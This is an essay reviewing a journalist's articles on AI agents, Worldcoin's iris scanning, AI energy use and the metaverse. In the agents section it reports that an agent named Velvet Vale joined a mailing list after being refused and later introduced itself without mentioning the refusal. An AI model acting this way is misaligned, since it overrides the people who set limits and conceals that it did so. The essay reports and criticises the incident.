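Lobe returned to delegated decisions on 2 March 2026 with *Künstliche Intelligenz macht keine Impulskäufe* ("Artificial intelligence doesn't buy on impulse"). According to the standfirst, AI agents will soon shop and plan trips for people, and new social norms could arise when bots deal with one another. It ends with the question "Ist das etwa gut?" (roughly, "Surely that isn't a good thing?"), which suggests scepticism because *etwa* usually shows that the speaker expects a no.

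In an interview with Max Planck Forschung (2026), the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi explains that a language model does nothing on its own, and that the computing environment around it is what matters for an agent. OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in January 2026, provides such an environment on a user's own computer.

Moltbook is a discussion site for these agents, modelled on the forum Reddit. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, according to DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026). He built it with an agent named Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Within a week, agents there were posting about faith, melancholy and conspiracies against their makers. These posts are weak evidence of what bots would do by themselves, because owners can give their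 agents a personality, as Michigan Public's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026) notes. Humans can also post by typing the commands meant for agents, as the University of Melbourne's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* explains.

Giordano De Marzo, Andres Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Much of the agents' behaviour resembled that of people on forums. Activity and popularity were very unevenly distributed, and attention to posts faded with time. Unlike with people, however, upvotes didn't grow in proportion to the size of a discussion.

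This does not show that new social norms have formed. A norm involves expectations, and usually some disapproval of those who break it, whereas attention can fade without anyone expecting anything. The models have also learned from human conversation, so some of the resemblance may be imitation. And agents chatting on a forum have nothing to lose, unlike a buyer's agent bargaining with a hotel's agent.

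When Lobe's article appeared, such agents were mostly for hobbyists. Platformer considered OpenClaw unsafe for anyone without serious technical expertise, and the blogger stdm, in *The Moltbook and OpenClaw FAQ*, thought it would take many years for agents to become secure and therefore practical. But by November 2026, Meta's own agent, Muse, was in use.

The early complaints were about ordinary mishaps. In the November podcast *Der Agent hat meine Hausaufgaben gefressen! (mit Nora Hespers)*, Karlmeier (2026) discussed Muse in connection with other people's bank balances and chats and an unwanted Airbnb booking. In *KI-Agent bestellt 72 Eier* (2026), an agent doing the weekly shop added 72 eggs and couldn't explain why. Lobe's headline still holds on a strict reading, because the agent felt no desire for eggs, although the customer ended up with them anyway.

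In *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür*, Kettemann describes how an agent called Velvet Vale asked to join the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, which has about 7,500 subscribers. The association refused in early September. The agent signed up anyway through the automatic registration, read the list for weeks and introduced itself on 15 October without mentioning the refusal. The association removed it within hours, and more than 100 replies followed in two days, most of them critical. Kettemann objects that the agent had enough autonomy to get around the refusal but not enough responsibility to answer for doing so. A private individual had provided the technology and presumably the instructions, but remained out of sight.

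Here people set the norm, and the agent broke it. People also set other limits that autumn. Karlmeier's programme covered the messaging app Signal, which was blocking screenshots because of AI agents, and the Irish data protection authority, which had stopped the training of another agent, Grok Bot. Norms may still develop among shopping agents once enough of them trade with each other. But if a few companies supply most of the agents, those companies will choose which shops an agent searches first and when it must ask before paying. Their default settings could shape people's purchases long before any norms develop among the agents.

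## How he treats the promises of technology leaders

Lobe was already writing about technology companies' promises before ChatGPT. In October 2022 he rejected the fully automated city that excites these companies, which isn't so smart according to the standfirst in taz. In September 2023 he wrote about Silicon Valley investors who wanted to build a model town in California. The headline, "Die Superreichen proben den Auszug" ("The super-rich rehearse their exit"), casts doubt on their motives. None of the articles in the newspaper's list of his work deals with warnings of human extinction or the 2023 open letters about AI.

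### Altman's plan to scan everyone's eyes

*Das Auge als Ausweis* ("The eye as identity card") appeared on 10 August 2023. According to the standfirst, Sam Altman wants to scan everyone's eyes and protect people from AI, but storing biometric data (bodily measurements that identify a person) is more likely to do harm. This is an objection to Altman's remedy, and it leaves open whether people need protection from AI and whether he is sincere.

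Altman's own description was broader and less dramatic. ECAEF's *The promise and peril of Worldcoin* quotes him as wanting "a global financial and identity network based on proof of personhood", which he thought especially important in the age of AI. The standfirst leaves out the financial part. The project, then called Worldcoin and now World, belongs to Tools for Humanity, a company that Altman and the German entrepreneur Alex Blania founded in 2019. It addresses the real problem that one person can run thousands of online accounts and use a language model to make each sound like a different person.

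A new user installs an app and looks into the Orb, a white sphere about the size of a beach ball with a camera inside. The Orb lights up the eye with near-infrared light, which people can hardly see. BSI's *Iris recognition*, a guide from Germany's federal office for IT security, explains that this light passes through the pigment of dark eyes and reveals the fine bands of tissue in the iris. These bands differ even between identical twins and change little over a lifetime. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* notes that the Orb also checks that it is scanning a living person and not a printed picture.

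Software then turns the picture into an iris code, a row of 12,800 ones and zeros according to Time's *The Orb Will See You Now*. Two pictures of the same eye rarely produce identical codes, because the lighting and the eyelids vary. The system therefore counts the places where the new code differs from each registered code. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in roughly 6,400 places, about as many as two series of coin tosses would, while codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. If the number falls below a set threshold, the person has registered before and gets nothing. Otherwise the app receives a World ID and, in most countries, some of the project's cryptocurrency, worth about 42 dollars according to Time.

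A World ID doesn't reveal a name. According to The Conversation, it only establishes that the user is "a unique and real person". More precisely, it establishes that such a person once stood in front of an Orb, which is weak evidence of who is typing a year later. Whoever sent the agent Velvet Vale to the internet researchers' mailing list could presumably have passed the Orb's eye scan and lent the agent their World ID. Requiring World IDs would still have given the list some protection, since the same person couldn't have obtained fifty IDs for fifty agents.

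### What the project has to store

Lobe's objection concerns what the project has to keep from earlier scans. The Orb can delete every photograph, but the project couldn't recognise a person who comes back for a second ID without keeping something from the first scan. People can't change their irises the way they can change a stolen password.

The company replies that nobody holds the data in usable form. According to W3C's *CCG Weekly* minutes (2025), its chief architect, Adrian Ludwig, told a web standards group that the Orb encrypts the data, sends them to the user's device and keeps nothing. To compare iris codes, the project uses multi-party computation, which lets several organisations compute on data that none of them can see.

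In a simplified version with two organisations, the system hides each digit of the code by picking a 0 or 1 at random and giving it to the first organisation. The second receives the same digit if the secret digit is 0 and the opposite digit if it is 1. Each organisation's digit looks random on its own, and only the two together determine the secret. The organisations can exchange further scrambled numbers to check whether two codes are close enough to come from the same eye, without reconstructing either code.

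This is a good answer, but it came late. The project was still storing complete iris codes when Lobe's article appeared, and it announced the new method and the deletion of the old codes only in May 2024. On 21 August 2023, eleven days after the article, the blog Cryptography Engineering (2023) reported fewer red flags than its author had expected. He still worried that the company might be careless or might later make business decisions that hurt its users. Splitting the codes helps with carelessness, because a thief would have to break into several organisations, but it helps less with business decisions, because the organisations could agree to recombine the pieces.

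Regulators mostly shared Lobe's concern. GZERO Media's *What's up with Worldcoin?* reports that the project had to stop operating in Spain, Portugal and Hong Kong. The main European decision came in December 2024 from the data protection authority in Bavaria, where the company has its European subsidiary. The authority ordered the company to introduce a deletion procedure that complies with European law, obtain explicit consent for certain steps, and delete some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis, but it didn't ban the scans.

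The company appealed, arguing that its new method makes the data anonymous and that European data protection law therefore doesn't apply. Deleting every trace of their codes would let users go back to an Orb and register as somebody new, but without that option they have made a permanent decision in return for a small amount of cryptocurrency.

### Motive and remedy

Other critics questioned Altman's motive. ECAEF finds it ironic that his new company promises to solve a problem that OpenAI had made more urgent, and points out that the project originally promised to distribute money to everyone on earth. Citation Needed suggests checking back in a month or two to see whether the problem the company says it will solve has changed again. Time's kinder account says that when Altman co-founded the company, he expected the technology he was developing at OpenAI to end an era of the internet. The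 two accounts are compatible, because a person who expects AI to take over much of the work might want both a basic income and a way to prevent anyone from collecting it twice.

Lobe's line of attack is the better one. A man who profits from both a problem and its solution may still have a good solution, and readers can examine the storage of iris codes without knowing what he intends. But a claim of "harm" has to be judged against an alternative. A German identity card can already confirm to a website that its holder is over 18 without revealing the holder's name, and a state could offer proof of uniqueness in a similar way. Such a system would spare people the eye scan, but it would be of little use to those whose state issues no reliable papers or uses them to persecute its critics.

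The need for some proof that a user is human has probably grown since 2023. Fortune (2026) cites a Juniper Research forecast that losses from advertising fraud will rise from 56 billion dollars in 2025 to more than 131 billion in 2030, and concludes that a better way to tell people from machines may not be so ridiculous. But fraudsters can fake clicks without generative AI, so only part of that sum supports Altman's case.

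The project was still expanding in 2026. According to Fortune, it had just announced an extension of World ID. Splice Today counted six American cities with Orbs in June and reported plans to put thousands of them in petrol stations and corner shops. In an earlier promotional article on BeInCrypto, the project claimed more than 16 million verified people and 1,500 Orbs in 23 countries. That many iris scans are a concern for a data protection authority, but they cover only about 0.2 per cent of humanity, so a website that required a World ID would lose almost all its visitors.

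### AI as a remedy for climate change

In *Die Klimakiller-Intelligenz* ("The climate-killer intelligence"), published on 28 July 2023, Lobe objected that a promise made across the industry leaves out AI's own harm to the climate. According to the standfirst, AI is seen as a new key technology, including for fighting the climate crisis, but has a literally dirty secret.

Lobe had been making this point for years. His article *KI ist alles andere als grün* ("AI is anything but green") appeared on the science site Spektrum.de in July 2019. *Gekommen, um zu bleiben* (Blüthmann and Lübcke, 2023), a teaching guide from the University of Hamburg, cites the article as its source for the enormous resource consumption of ChatGPT. The article predates ChatGPT by more than three years, so it can support a general worry about AI but not a statement about that program.

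"Secret" was a fair word in 2023, because outsiders had to estimate what the companies didn't publish. The researcher Raghavendra Selvan and colleagues estimated that the last successful training run of GPT-3 had used about 189 megawatt-hours, the Süddeutsche Zeitung (2023) reported. Fricke (2023), in *Energy Consumption of AI*, gave 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly seven times as much. Selvan stressed that his figure covered only part of the energy used to develop the model, since developers train many versions before they keep one.

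Estimates for ordinary use were just as shaky. Förtsch, in *Künstliche Intelligenz und ihr Stromhunger*, examines the often repeated figure of 2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT request and finds that the industry still discloses too little for a simple answer. In June 2025 Altman put the average request at 0.34 watt-hours but did not explain how he got the number. Two months later Google published a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant, along with its method, which included cooling and idle machines but not training. If these figures are roughly right, 2.9 watt-hours was about ten times too high for the systems of 2025.

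A small figure per request can still produce a large total. In July 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion requests a day. With Altman's figure, a year's electricity comes to:

0.34 watt-hours × 2.5 billion requests × 365 days ≈ 310 gigawatt-hours

That much electricity would supply nearly 90,000 German households. Yet a person who sends twenty requests a day uses only about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a year, at a cost of roughly one euro. Because individual use is so small, the digital artist Jon Ippolito's app for comparing footprints can make a chatbot look harmless. In an interview with EWS Schönau, a German green-electricity cooperative, the interviewer notes that their video call used as much energy as a language model would need to write several hundred paragraphs.

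The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (April 2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of all electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. ChatGPT's 310 gigawatt-hours are less than a thousandth of the 2024 figure. Most of the rest goes to work unrelated to chatbots, such as storing files, streaming films and running company software. But a figure for a typical text request leaves out the electricity used for training, video generation and agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task. *Unverhältnismäßige KI?* (2026), a statement to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, therefore warns against looking only at relative efficiency.

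Forecasts for 2030 deserve some suspicion. *AI at the expense of climate protection*, an Oeko-Institut study for Greenpeace, also forecasts that the energy needs of data centres will double by then. But in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, McKibben cites the energy expert Amory Lovins, who points out that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. The actual share was far lower. Even a wrong forecast can do damage if utilities build power stations to meet the predicted demand. In *Heisshunger nach Energie*, Diermann reports that technology companies that once used renewables in their advertising are turning to new gas plants and very old nuclear ones.

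The International Energy Agency is more favourable to the industry than Lobe's headline. It estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications, for example to run power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5 per cent of the energy sector's total. In its main scenario, the emissions of data centres stay below 1.5 per cent. Those numbers make "climate killer" hard to defend. But data centres emit as soon as they run on fossil power, while the savings depend on thousands of companies and grid operators adopting the right software. The agency saw no momentum that would ensure this. AI can also help oil companies extract more oil. Lobe was right to mention the emissions alongside the promised benefit, though the emissions alone don't refute the promise.

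### Horizon Worlds and the record of big promises

The promise behind Horizon Worlds had already failed when Lobe took a last tour of it for taz on 28 May 2026. Mark Zuckerberg had called the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people would enter through headsets, "the next frontier" when he renamed Facebook in 2021, as Quartz recalls. Ara's *Zuckerberg's metaverse couldn't go far without legs* (2026) puts the project's cost at more than 83 billion dollars and says the platform never had more than 300,000 monthly users. The standfirst of Lobe's article slightly overstates the closure by saying that Meta will switch the platform off in June. heise online's *Meta pulls the plug* explains that only the headset version was to end, while the phone and web version would continue. Mollman's *Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse is getting slammed in internal documents* (2022) had reported disappointing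 results as early as October 2022.

Looking back at old promises is still useful because the industry seldom does it. Wählisch (2026) argues in *The Metaverse is Dead. Long Live the Hype* that companies keep hype alive by renaming their technologies, and asks who checks whether they kept their earlier promises. Worldcoin fits this pattern fairly well, since it changed its name to World while its stated purpose moved from basic income to proof of personhood.

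Zuckerberg's failure with the metaverse was a poor basis for predicting that generative AI would stall too. The metaverse failed because few people wanted to spend time there, whereas ChatGPT has never lacked users. Generative AI has also improved quickly. Models that struggled in early 2023 to write a page of code without mistakes can now complete whole programming projects.

Lobe's two objections from that summer don't depend on AI progress stalling. Better imitations of people make Altman's problem more serious, but a person still can't replace an iris. Even if more capable models help engineers design a better power grid, a local authority still has to approve the new lines.
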